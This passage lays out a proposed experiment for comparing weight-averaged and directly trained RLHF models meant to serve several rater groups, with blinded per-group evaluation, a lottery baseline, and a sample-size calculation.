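1. Fix the welfare rule before training. They must say how much each group counts, how they will put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and how the rule will choose λ.
2. Train one ingredient model per group from the same reference model, with the same β. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Train other models directly on the weighted sum of the groups' rewards. If the rule can choose from eleven averaged models, it should also be able to choose from eleven directly trained ones.
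4. Include the reference model and a lottery that picks one group's ingredient model at random for each request.
5. Ask new members of each group to use the models on new prompts, without knowing which is which, and report satisfaction separately for each group.

The choice of raters can change the result. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on all of PRISM's raters with training based on sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lot. The paper also warns that different training data can produce updates of different sizes, even with the same number of training steps. In a test of averaging, this could give one group extra influence, so the researchers should measure how far each ingredient model's weights moved during training and handle any differences by the rule they fixed in advance.

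Reporting results separately for each group matters because errors can cancel in the overall figure. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points for each, yet it matches the overall figure of 50%. Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal such errors, but the estimates become less certain because each group has fewer people.

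Participants should use each model for a whole session, because they cannot tell from a single answer whether it compromises consistently or alternates between styles. The comparisons would help distinguish the possible reasons for failure. If both groups are happier with the directly trained model than with the averaged one, averaging has failed to reproduce a better compromise. If the two models do equally well but both groups prefer the lottery, the weighted sum was probably a poor target. If the groups cannot agree on what counts as a fair result, better training will not resolve the disagreement.

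Such a test needs many more judgments than Personalized Soups had. Each group would need about 780 comparisons that don't end in a tie to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If raters declared ties as often as they did when comparing Personalized Soups with prompted multi-objective training, each group would need about 1,230 comparisons in total. The number would be higher if each person judged several answers, because one person's judgments are not independent.
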